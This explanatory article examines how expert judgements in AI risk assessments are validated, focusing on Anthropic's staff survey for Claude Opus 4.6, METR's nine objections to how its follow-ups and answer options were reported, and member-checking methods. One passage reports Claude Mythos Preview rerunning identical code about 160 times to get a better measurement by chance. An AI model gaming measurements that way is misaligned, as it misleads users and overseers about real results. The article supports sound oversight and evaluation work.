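# Validating expert judgements about AI risks: feedback rounds, sign-off and non-response

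## Why AI risk assessments rely on expert judgement, and what it means to validate it

An AI risk assessment is a written argument about how much harm an AI system could do. The companies that build the most capable models write most of these assessments themselves, usually around the time of a release. The argument tends to depend on whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, break into a corporate network, or take over the work of the engineers who built it. A company usually sets a threshold beforehand, meaning a level of ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. If it concludes that a new model falls below the threshold, which is called a rule-out, it can release the model under its existing safeguards.

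Companies used to rely on automated tests to rule out risks, but they increasingly ask experts. Expert elicitation is the general name for a planned procedure for obtaining judgements, often probabilities, from people with relevant knowledge. In a survey, everyone answers the same set questions. In an interview, a researcher talks with one person and can ask what an answer meant. In a panel, the organisers pick the members in advance and combine their answers, sometimes after the members have seen one another's reasons. Outsiders can in principle rerun an automated test but not an opinion, so anyone who bases a safety claim on opinions needs another way to check them.

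### Saturated tests

In an automated rule-out, the developer tests a model on tasks that are easier than the dangerous activity and that any model capable of the activity should manage. If the model fails, it presumably cannot do the dangerous activity either. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for that capability, so once models pass, the test no longer shows whether they have it. Researchers then call the test saturated.

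Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February, illustrates how little room many capability tests had left to measure improvement. On a task to speed up low-level code, Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup represented about 40 hours of expert work. The model reached 427-fold with experimental scaffolding (the software around a model that supplies its tools and organises its work) and 190-fold with the usual kind. It solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, when given thirty tries at each. It was also the first Claude model to pass the lower thresholds on all six tasks in a computational-biology set. A few tests could still measure some improvement. On 45 hard software problems, the model solved an average of 21.24, slightly below the threshold of 22.5.

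Anthropic concluded that evaluations "may also need to depend more on expert judgments", as they already did for other risks. It relied mainly on a survey of sixteen of its own technical staff to assess the entry-level researcher threshold, which is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company.

A company whose tests are saturated could write harder ones rather than poll its staff, and Anthropic said it might write some. But the threshold concerns work that runs for weeks under vague instructions, and the company suspected that measuring effects on real work would be cheaper and eventually more accurate than another fixed set of tasks. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, was unimpressed. As he saw it, the model had outgrown the tests, the company had replaced them with a survey, and executives had then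 decided on impressions. He still thought the release was correct, partly because he found the old tests more informative than Anthropic did. The model scored slightly above some marks and below others, which suggested to him that it was getting close to the threshold.

The problem remains. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September it said that a test of how well a model can run an influence campaign appeared to be saturated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Assessments need not rely on judgement alone, though. In its *System Card*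 (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic combines its judgement that the model is far from substituting for research staff with internal measures of the pace of development and with outside testing.

The older tests also involved more judgement than is apparent from their scores. In one trial for Opus 4.6, people with doctorates wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of 18 possible. Anthropic had earlier said that an average below 4.5 failures among people using the model would be an important warning sign. After further analysis and discussions with experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which is harder for a model to reach. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, above both thresholds, but an average between them would have counted as a warning sign only under the old one. On a set of "creative biology" questions, the model scored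 about 60%, while biology PhDs scored 14% on a subset of them. Anthropic said it was unclear what score should count as passing.

### Harms without a track record

Even a perfect measure of an AI model's abilities would not show how much harm to expect. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities but not for risk. As an example of a risk threshold, they cite the American aviation regulator's requirement that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Their own method calculates expected harm by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much damage follows. If criminals attempt an attack ten times a year, succeed one time in fifty, and do $5 million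 of damage each time they succeed, the expected loss is $1 million a year. If an AI model raises the success rate to one in ten, the expected loss rises to $5 million a year.

The figures in that example are invented, and real ones are scarce. Murray and colleagues found little data on realised harms directly attributable to AI systems. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years limits how high the baseline can be. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for the missing numbers, as analysts of nuclear power have done for decades. Because these numbers are multiplied together, an expert who is wrong about the success rate by a factor of five makes the final estimate wrong by the same factor.

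### Whom to ask

Staff at the developer know the model best. They may have used it for weeks before anyone outside sees it, and when the question is whether it could do their job, they know what the job involves. But they also work for a company that wants to release it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Anthropic is preparing to list its shares, and that the public's knowledge of the risks comes primarily from the companies. Discussing an OpenAI release, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained of a private company "grading its own homework".

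This interest can also push answers towards overstating what a model can do, since people who like a tool may overrate it. In informal polls on Slack, the office messaging service, Anthropic employees put their own speedup from the latest model at up to twelve times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which had access to the company's internal data, treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and a faster individual does not make an equally faster company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. That is decent evidence of how much they value the agents, but OpenAI's separate estimate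 that the agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours is more useful for judging what the agents can do unaided.

Outside specialists know the domain where the harm would happen. To red-team Opus 4.6 (deliberately try to get dangerous help out of it), Anthropic brought in more than a dozen virologists, immunologists, synthetic biologists and biosecurity researchers. A virologist can tell a protocol that would work from one that only sounds plausible, but she may have had little time with the model and may know nothing about who would want to misuse it. Anthropic acknowledges this second gap and attributes it partly to restricted information. Murray and colleagues found so few people expert in both AI and a given risk domain that they are trying out language models as estimators, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts.

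Outsiders have interests too. Specialists have some reason to find danger if their field is funded because it is dangerous, and to be agreeable if they hope to be invited back. Developers can also attach conditions to access. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discloses that METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR reports that Anthropic redacted nothing, and says it wants to remove the general veto in future.

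Forecasters are people practised at estimating the probability of uncertain events, and their accuracy is often scored publicly. They tend to be good at considering how often similar events happen and at distinguishing "unlikely" from "impossible". They usually lack experience working in a laboratory or with an unreleased model. Their main stake is their reputation for being right, which encourages care much more on questions that will be settled next year than on questions that may never be settled.

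### Four questions about a judgement

Validation, as the word is used here, means checking an elicited judgement for one or more of four things:

- Did the researcher record the answer as the expert meant it?
- Do the experts agree with one another?
- Are they accurate?
- Did the researcher hear the right people?

A judgement can pass any three of the four questions and fail the other. Suppose a company asks ten specialists how many of a hundred unpublished laboratory problems its next model will solve. The company plans to publish the median, and to report that the specialists agree if all their answers fall within ten points of one another. The answers run from 27 to 35, with a median of 31. A month later the model solves 30.

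Two of the ten specialists had pictured a person helping the model, and would each have said 29 for the model alone. Their views were therefore recorded wrongly, even though the forecast is still close, the specialists still agree, and the company asked the right people.

If all ten specialists understand the question but their answers range from 5 to 60 around the same median, the forecast is as good as before, but the specialists don't agree. If they agree closely on 31 and the model solves 70, the company has accurately recorded the judgement of a well-chosen group, but the group was wrong. In the last case, the answers are clear, close together and match the result, but half of the problems are in chemistry and all ten specialists are virologists. The forecast was right by luck, and the company could not have told from the answers that the group lacked the expertise for half of the problems.

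These failures can be detected at different times. A researcher can check the record with the experts within days, and can measure agreement as soon as the answers are in. Coverage is harder to check because somebody has to decide who the right people are. In discussing its own staff, Anthropic noted that heavy users of a model may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who hardly use it can't have an informed opinion.

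Researchers can check the accuracy of a forecast only once the outcome is known, and some predicted events never happen. If a company adds safeguards because experts predicted a disaster, and no disaster follows, the experts may still have been right, because the safeguards may have prevented it. A single event also can't show whether a probability was a good estimate, since things with a 20% chance do happen. Researchers therefore test calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, over many questions.

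METR's finding about the pace of work at Anthropic is a reason not to use agreement among experts as a stand-in for accuracy in the meantime. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate was about two times, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. That estimate is uncertain, and it may not measure quite the same thing as Greenblatt's figure. But METR's team and Greenblatt were some of the best-informed people outside the companies, and they both seem to have underestimated the speedup.

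### What a survey number measures

Survey results are usually reported as counts. *Excerpts and notes on mythos model card* cites an Anthropic survey in which 1 of 18 participants thought Claude Mythos Preview was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. That is about 6% of respondents. The survey does not support a 6% probability that the model is such a replacement, though the result is easily misread that way.

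The answers to a yes-or-no question give the share of respondents who hold a view, but discard most of the information about the probability each respondent assigns to the claim. Suppose ten experts each think there is a 40% chance that a model has crossed some threshold. If they are asked whether it is more likely than not, none will say yes, although they all think the danger is substantial. In general, if *k* out of *n* respondents put the probability above a cutoff *c*, the average probability can lie anywhere from *kc*/*n* to *c* + *k*(1 − *c*)/*n*. With ten respondents and a cutoff of 50%, the average can be anywhere from 0% to 50% if none say yes, and from 5% to 55% if one does.

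METR raised this objection to the Opus 4.6 survey, where the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. thezvi went further, arguing that a 10% chance that the model had crossed the threshold should already have been enough to treat it as having done so. The right cutoff is debatable, but if it is 10%, a question about 50% is the wrong one for ruling out that the model crossed the threshold, because it doesn't distinguish a 5% chance from a 45% chance.

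Better questions would show what the experts believe, but those beliefs could still be wrong. A model either has an ability or lacks it, so "the probability that the claim is true" has to mean the probability supported by all the available evidence. Ten colleagues who have read the same internal reports and tried the model on the same sort of work can all miss the same thing. Polling ten more of them will make the average more stable but no more accurate.

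METR saw this happen in a trial in which experienced developers worked on software projects they knew well, with an AI assistant from early 2025. Ferra.ru's *ИИ замедлил опытных разработчиков при работе с привычным кодом* reports that the developers expected to save about a quarter of their time and afterwards still believed they had worked faster, when they had taken nearly 20% longer. If METR had only polled them, it would have found a clear, probably confident majority for a claim that was false of the group as a whole.

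## The Anthropic staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's review

Anthropic's survey of its staff on Claude Opus 4.6 is better documented than most internal polls. Anthropic published the staff's first answers alongside its final count, and METR later obtained the questions and a summary of what happened between the two.

### From five dissenters to none

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic asked sixteen members of its technical staff whether better scaffolding and tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. A yes meant a probability above 50%. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, but this time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles.

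Eleven of the sixteen respondents said such a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible with the tools the model had. At face value, nearly a third thought the model had reached the entry-level researcher threshold or probably would within three months.

Anthropic then contacted all five of these people directly. It explained that several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. For example, some had said that the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help, or had reported very little gain in their own productivity. An entry-level researcher has to manage week-long tasks, so anyone who gave both answers had probably misread something, and it was reasonable to ask them about it. But Anthropic contacted all five, not only the "several" whose answers were surprising, and it reported no similar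 check on the eleven who had answered "unlikely".

Anthropic said that each of the five had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, took a more pessimistic view of the model. It did not publish how many fell into each group. In its summary, it wrote that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become a drop-in replacement within three months.

The written comments mostly support a low rating. Respondents complained that the model lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of context in large codebases. But several thought it had enough "raw power" for entry-level work, and Anthropic mentions that the model sometimes finished week-long tasks in under a day with some human guidance.

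Anthropic set no pass mark for this survey in advance, saying only that it would broadly expect a model over the threshold to get many yeses, from most or all parts of the company. It had been more specific about Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, when it would rule out the threshold if fewer than half of respondents thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below 3×. The first answers on Opus 4.6 would have met both conditions, since the five dissenters were 31% of the sixteen respondents and the median reported boost was 100%, or 2×. Anthropic could therefore have defended its rule-out without reducing the number of dissenters to zero.

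The survey count made little practical difference at first. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on which safeguards a model needs, a model over this threshold required a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic decided to write that case anyway, because it said it was in "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult". It considered its grounds for ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold more tenuous than for any previous model, and expected that models in the near future could cross it.

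The survey mattered more in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out later that month and covers all of the company's models and safeguards. One section discusses AI systems that could speed up research enough to upset the balance of power between countries or, if they have dangerous goals of their own, cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not yet match an entry-level researcher and was therefore far from automating all of the company's AI research. It treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other dangerous fields, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Since most of the automated tests were saturated, the claim about entry-level researchers rested mainly on the survey. The report says, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

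### The missing answer

METR began its official review of that section on March 6, when Anthropic shared a supplement with the survey questions and details of the follow-up. In correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one of the five dissenters had never said, in direct answer to the question, that the model fell short. According to Anthropic, this person "was clearly answering something different".

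The respondent may well have misread the question, and if so the first answer should not count as a yes. But it doesn't follow that they would have said no. Someone who misreads a question and never returns to it might put the probability at 5% or at 60%. Anthropic's account of the five follow-ups was compatible with this, since people can explain that they had a different threshold in mind without giving a view on the right one. It was a mistake to treat an explanation of the first answer as a new answer.

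METR proposed reporting that one participant did not directly answer the question, and that after follow-up the other fifteen put the chance below 50%. This wording also mentions the follow-up, which the Risk Report entry omits. The system card mentions the follow-up but has the same wrong total as the Risk Report.

On April 27 METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review. The original assesses the Risk Report as it then stood. The updated version assumes, as a footnote explains, that Anthropic will make certain corrections, so it omits two objections, one about the missing answer and one about a missing word. As a result, METR found in the original version a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence, and no such problem in the updated version, although the Risk Report had not changed.

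METR published both on May 8 and recommended that people read the original. In the accompanying post, METR (2026) said it expected the public report to change in content, though not necessarily in the exact wording, and that it would publish a further review if the changes materially affected its opinions. It is unclear whether Anthropic made the revision.

In the month after the system card came out, Anthropic corrected one score on a web-search benchmark from 83.97% to 83.73%. The survey doesn't appear in the card's list of changes up to March 6, but METR's review only began that day.

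### METR's nine objections

METR sorts the issues it raises by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue introduces meaningful uncertainty about some claim but does not affect the key conclusion, and a critical issue probably does affect it. METR raised nine issues and called none critical.

| Issue | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant (original review only) |
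| The lowest available answer covered everything below 50% | Significant |
| Staff may be poorly calibrated about what AI does for their work | Significant |
| AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no explicit argument for using AI research as an early proxy for other fields | Significant |
| Following up with employees could bias answers towards lower risk | Minor |
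| The survey's title and wording may have favoured low-risk answers | Minor |
| Only sixteen people responded | Minor |
| The Risk Report left out the word "modest" | Minor (original review only) |

These ratings depend on what METR knew from other sources. METR says that without outside evidence it would probably have requested much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not reassured it. A rating of "significant" therefore means that METR had other reasons to accept the conclusion, not that the survey was nearly good enough to support it.

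METR gave the follow-up a mild rating partly because it saw no sign of strong pressure on the five employees, although it had access only to summaries. It worries more generally that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

The small sample is also a fairly minor problem. Even if the sixteen had been a random sample and none had said yes, the result would have been compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about 17% of all technical staff saying yes. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would only give a better estimate of how many employees hold an opinion. METR's doubts were mostly about how much weight that opinion deserved.

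METR doubted that the respondents were well calibrated, because its own trial with software developers had shown how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their work. It was especially sceptical that they could judge the most that a model they had hardly used might do with better tooling. This is a problem for the survey, because it asked for exactly that judgement and Anthropic had just widened the sample beyond the model's heaviest users. The added respondents make the sample more representative, but they are also likely to know less about the model.

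Two objections would stand even if the survey had been perfect. METR thinks Anthropic is probably right that automation of AI research is an early sign of automation elsewhere, but wanted an argument for this, for example a comparison of AI models with human experts in several fields, or a report of what happened when experts tried to automate their own work. METR did not investigate the claim in depth because it lacks expertise in areas such as weapons and cybersecurity. It marked itself "uncertain" on whether the finding about AI research was enough to consider the wider risk low.

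The other objection is that research could accelerate dramatically while people still have jobs in it. In METR's example, AI systems do all the engineering, experiments and analysis, while humans choose the overall direction. Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry cover models that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, but the key survey question was only about replacing someone. The Risk Report includes a little evidence on acceleration. Anthropic plots how quickly its models improve, and estimated with low confidence that progress had been relatively steady for about a year.

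### What "unlikely" could hide

The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have been 0 of 16 whether all sixteen people thought the chance was 40% or one in a thousand. A company would presumably want to prepare very differently in those two cases.

METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". Suppose twelve of the sixteen respondents choose this option and four choose "unlikely". The average probability must then be below (12 × 1% + 4 × 50%) / 16, which is about 13%. If the same respondents had answered with Anthropic's original options, we could conclude only that the average was below 50%. If all sixteen chose the new option, the average would be below 1%, which could support a claim of very low risk.

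METR's alternative was to let people enter any percentage. That is better if respondents can distinguish a 2% chance from a 10% chance, because it shows whether everyone has a small worry or two people have a large one. It would also make the effect of a follow-up easier to see. Someone who moves from "likely" to "unlikely" becomes a no instead of a yes in the published count, but may only have gone from 55% to 45%.

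METR gave the missing answer and the coarse answer options the same rating, but the options probably matter more. A correct count would have been none of fifteen, with one answer missing. With finer options, the survey might have shown an average belief near 1% or near 40%.

In the survey, Anthropic asked respondents about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but it left out "modest" in both the Risk Report and the system card. The word limits how much engineering respondents should have imagined. A researcher who thinks the model could replace a junior colleague, but only after a major rebuild of its tools, would answer "unlikely" in the survey but might answer "likely" to the question as Anthropic later described it. Some respondents may have held roughly this view, since several said that weak tooling, scaffolding and awareness of context held the model back in ways that would take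 significant effort to fix. The three-month limit reduces the difference because it restricts how much a team could rebuild. METR called the overstatement slight.

METR also thought the survey's presentation could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is the next of its AI safety levels. In the opening line, Anthropic told staff that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to telling staff the survey's purpose, but found it plausible that the title and opening made staff somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the level out. The table's label seems worse, because respondents learn from it what the company expects before they answer. Nobody has measured the effect. Anthropic could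 do so by giving half of the respondents a neutral version, but with eight people in each group it would detect only a very large difference.

METR also suggested using neutral wording, surveying more people, and describing what access respondents had to the model and for how long. Anthropic had described access better in the Opus 4.5 survey, reporting that respondents spent over two hours deliberately testing the model on their own work, took notes and kept transcripts. For Opus 4.6, it disclosed that some of the experience respondents drew on was with earlier versions of the model.

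### Why METR still agreed

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D was very low. But it said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original Risk Report.

Anthropic privately provided some of the additional evidence, including an analysis of how staff used the model, results on an index of general capability, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this material meaningful but not sufficient. It also relied on its own evaluations, which estimate how long a software task a model can complete, measured by the time the task would take a human. By the time of the review, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months, with no credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science.

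The months of public use are decent evidence, because many skilled people had access to the model and a reason to automate their work. They are weaker evidence about what happens inside AI companies, which may not publish it. More importantly, nobody had this evidence in February, when Anthropic made its argument. A company can't use evidence from after a release to decide whether to release a model, so METR's agreement in May does little to show that the argument was good enough at the time.

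### Surveys on other models

Anthropic has surveyed its staff about new models since at least Claude Opus 4 in 2025, whose system card included an internal use survey. Over the rounds from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview, the company changed both the question and the people it asked, so these rounds do not form a consistent series.

| Model | Respondents | What Anthropic asked about | Result |
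|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 7 researchers | Completely automating a junior researcher's work | 0 yes |
| Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users | Completely automating a junior researcher's work | 0 yes; two described it as a near-complete replacement |
| Opus 4.6 | 16, from a wider range of roles | Replacing an entry-level researcher within three months | 5 "likely" or "already" at first; after follow-up 15 "unlikely" and 1 missing |
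| Mythos Preview | 18 | Replacing an entry-level researcher now, or with three months of scaffolding work | 1 "already"; 4 put the chance at 50% with three months' work |

The survey in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* is the smallest of these. Six of the seven people estimated their productivity gain, and the median was 25%, compared with 100% for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because four of the seven attributed most of the gain to Claude Code, the company's coding tool, rather than the new model. Most of those who tested Opus 4.5 said they would rather lose the model than lose Claude Code. People who estimate how much the model helps them are therefore partly rating the tool they use it with.

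The two people who called Opus 4.5 a near-complete replacement attached meaningful caveats, and Anthropic counted neither as believing that it had crossed the threshold. This seems right as a matter of wording, since "near-complete" is not "complete". But this is another case where the 0 of 18 figure does not show that some people thought the model was close.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic published the initial survey answers without following up with respondents, and said so. It wrote that "we suspect those numbers would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6. Publishing the unadjusted answers avoids the error METR had found. Anthropic's suspicion may be correct, but it is a guess about what five people would have said, and the precedent is a follow-up in which one person never gave a direct answer.

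The headline results, 0 of 16 for Opus 4.6 and one yes plus four people at 50% for Mythos Preview, seem to exaggerate the shift in staff opinion between the two models. Before follow-up, five of sixteen people had placed Opus 4.6 at or likely to reach the level of an entry-level researcher. At most five of eighteen gave a comparable answer for Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic described that model as a striking leap over its predecessor. Perhaps the second group was more sceptical, or people had raised their standards as they got used to better models. With so few respondents, it could also be chance. Whatever the reason, these surveys don't seem able to measure the differences between models that Anthropic needs to know about.

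### From surveys to measures of pace

By then Anthropic had also changed the threshold. Under its revised policy, the focus is no longer on an entry-level researcher but on whether a model could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or could dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The second criterion addresses the gap METR had pointed out, since research could speed up without anyone losing their job. A survey about replacing junior staff provides only indirect evidence on that criterion. Anthropic notes that doubling each person's output would probably not come close to doubling the rate of progress, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns.

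Anthropic treated the Mythos Preview survey as supporting evidence. It concluded that the model had not reached the threshold mainly because staff used it extensively and the model did not seem close to substituting for them, especially the more senior ones. The company describes this as a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who applies the policy, based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. It concedes that the basis for such a judgement is hard to make clear to others.

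To convey that basis, Anthropic published examples of the model failing at research tasks. In one, a user asked the model to make some code run faster. After finishing the optimisation, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code to try to get a better measurement by chance. Outsiders can assess an example like this for themselves, which they can't do with a count of yes answers. But Anthropic chose the examples, so they can show that the model has a weakness but not how often it matters.

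Anthropic also introduced a measure that does not depend on anyone's impression of the model. It combines scores on hundreds of benchmarks, for about 300 models, into one capability index, and compares the recent rate of improvement with an earlier rate. If progress has not accelerated, AI cannot be accelerating it, and Anthropic can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. For Mythos Preview, however, capability improved faster than the earlier trend, and Anthropic still needed judgement to explain why. It concluded that the cause was something other than AI doing the research, but said it held this conclusion with less confidence than for any prior model.

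Anthropic may have continued to survey staff about the models it released over the summer, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but it now has more direct evidence on the question. For Claude Opus 5.5, it combined its judgement with internal measures of the pace of development and outside testing. Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company's August risk report described signs of acceleration in models' ability to do automated R&D. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at Anthropic, could have asked for an external review of that report but had not. He thinks it should at least do so next time. The February report supports him, since its missing answer came to light only because an outside reviewer saw unpublished material.

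## Returning answers to experts: clarification, confirmation and change of mind

An expert may give a different answer when a researcher follows up on the first one. This can correct a faulty record, but it can also replace an honest answer with a more convenient one, and the final number may be the same either way.

### Four reasons an answer changes

Suppose a toxicologist fills in a form asking how likely it is that people without laboratory training could complete a certain procedure with an AI model's help. The researcher's spreadsheet lists her answer as 60% at first and 20% after a conversation.

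She may have misread the question, picturing beginners who had an experienced coach as well as the model. In that case 60% was a sincere answer to a different question, and 20% is her first answer to this one. Somebody may have typed 60% when she had written 20%. She may also have reconsidered, perhaps because the researcher mentioned a trial in which beginners got stuck at a step she had assumed was easy, in which case each number was her real opinion when she gave it. Or she may have yielded to pressure, saying 20% while still believing 60%, because her project lead told her that everyone else was below 25% and that the release was on Thursday.

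| What happened | Did her opinion change? | What trace it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| She had misread the question | No | The wording she took differently, and a new answer to the question as intended |
| The record was wrong | No | An original form, recording or message that contradicts the record |
| She reconsidered | Yes | Two dated answers, and the fact or argument that came between them |
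| She yielded to pressure | No | Often nothing except the new answer |

Yielding is hard to detect because experts who yield usually give another reason for changing their answer. An expert who says "I must have misunderstood the question" may be politely withdrawing an unwelcome answer, or she may really have misread the question. Yielding is more likely if she can't say what she misunderstood, explains herself in the interviewer's own words, or returns to her old answer when someone else asks her anonymously. However, an expert who did misread the question may also be vague about what she misunderstood.

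Publishing only the final number hides how answers changed during follow-up. It is better to publish the answers from before and after, with a count of each kind of change. For example, a company could report that 12 of 60 respondents first said yes, but three of them had misread the question, one changed her mind after a discussion, and eight still say yes. Readers who distrust the follow-up can use the original 12. They can also see that a quarter of those who said yes had misread the question, which suggests that some of those who said no had misread it too. Anthropic gave no such breakdown for Opus 4.6.

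Experts should change their minds when the evidence warrants it. But if a researcher gives a new fact to only one expert, the final average mixes opinions based on different information. The researcher should either give everyone the fact or report the first answers as the main result.

### Summary-back, step by step

In summary-back, researchers send respondents a summary of what they said and ask whether it is right. Qualitative researchers call this member checking. Guba (1981), writing about research in education, called it "the single most important action inquirers can take". He argued that because such research aims to describe how people see their situation, researchers can't check their descriptions against a reality independent of those people, so the best available test is whether the people recognise them. Guba and Yvonna Lincoln developed the case further in a 1985 book that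 qualitative researchers still argue about.

The argument applies only partly to AI risk, because whether a model can help a beginner make a toxin does not depend on a toxicologist's view. Her confirmation (an explicit statement that the recorded answer or summary is correct) shows only that the record matches her view.

Guba wanted researchers to check their work with respondents continuously and document how the responses changed it. He warned in a footnote that people may reject a finding for reasons of their own. The University of Connecticut's list of uses for member checks includes correcting errors and putting the respondent on record. Being on record may make experts more careful, but it could also make them reluctant to change their minds.

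Birt, Scott and colleagues (2016), in *Member checking*, describe a procedure with five steps, which they used in a study of 63 people who had recently learned that they had melanoma, a serious skin cancer:

1. They wrote a four-page summary of their provisional findings, with one theme to a page, anonymous quotations and empty space for comments.
2. They asked specialist nurses whether it was appropriate to contact each person. This ruled out thirteen people, of whom two had died, seven were too ill and four had uncertain addresses.
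3. They posted the summary to the other fifty, with a copy to keep and a copy to return within two weeks. The covering letter asked whether the findings matched their experience and whether they would like to change anything. It made clear that the results were not final, so that people would feel free to disagree.
4. They recorded who replied. Twenty-eight people did, and younger people were less likely to.
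5. They analysed the comments along with the original interviews, and planned to return to the data if people did not recognise their experiences.

Hardly anyone disagreed, so the researchers did not need to redo the analysis. They had also used the summary to ask a new question about what advice would have helped people who had been told their moles were harmless.

The document described the whole group, which works for checking themes. A company that intends to count individual answers should instead send each expert a summary of her own answers, as Birt and colleagues suggest for smaller studies. The summary should contain the question as she saw it, her answer as recorded, and any conditions she attached. The toxicologist's might read, "You put the chance at 20% for someone with a year of laboratory training. You gave no figure for complete beginners." She can then see whether the researcher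 has applied her 20% to people she was not talking about.

The message that accompanies an expert's returned answers should ask her what needs changing, because "please confirm" invites a quick yes. If she replies that she misread a question, the researcher should ask her the original question again in the same words and record the new answer. An explanation of her old answer is not enough, as Anthropic's follow-up with its five dissenters showed.

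### How many people reply, and what they change

Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009), in *Interviewee Transcript Review*, counted the changes people make when they get their own words back. They emailed full transcripts to 51 senior figures in Canadian health care. Twenty-two replied (43%), six of them to say that they had no changes. The other sixteen made 342 changes between them:

| Kind of change | Number |
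|---|---|
| Grammar, or rewording for clarity | 204 |
| New statements | 43 |
| Deleted statements | 39 |
| Corrected transcription errors | 39 |
| Details the interviewee had been unable to recall | 11 |
| Details the interviewee had got wrong | 6 |

Few transcription errors were left to correct because one of the researchers had already compared each transcript with the recording. Hagens and colleagues conclude that sending out full transcripts does little to improve accuracy. They recommend checking the recording first and then asking particular interviewees specific questions. But a researcher can't ask about a mistake she doesn't know about, and if an interviewee confidently gave the wrong date, probably only the interviewee will notice.

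The deletions are the most worrying result for anyone who collects opinions about risk. Seven people deleted statements, most of them opinions, and two removed comments that the researchers considered particularly important or controversial. Under the study's ethics rules, the researchers could not use the deleted material. The edited transcripts don't show whether these people had changed their minds or still held the views but didn't want them in writing, and either may have happened.

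Hagens and colleagues also point out that the edited transcripts contain people's second thoughts, while the unedited ones contain what people said on the spot. A researcher who analyses them together is comparing two kinds of data. The same problem arises whenever a researcher questions only some respondents again.

Reply rates vary widely. In *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression*, a focus-group study, 7 of 31 participants accepted an offer to review their transcripts, and none of their changes affected the analysis. All 20 teachers and teacher educators in *Differentiated instruction in EFL classrooms* replied, but 18 changed nothing and 2 asked for minor rewording. In *Clinician perspectives on the process of change*, 10 of 12 clinicians confirmed a summary of the results and suggested no changes.

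People sometimes agree out of politeness, deference or lack of time, so such results don't prove that the researchers had understood everyone. Some of the Canadian interviewees admitted that they had not read their transcripts carefully because of their length. In the study of clinicians, two of the principal investigators were also participants, and one of them led the clinical team, which may have made it awkward for the others to object. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* adds that participants are often poorly prepared to judge findings that researchers have anonymised and combined. The article disputes the view that member checking is a gold standard, and warns that careless use can make a study less valid.

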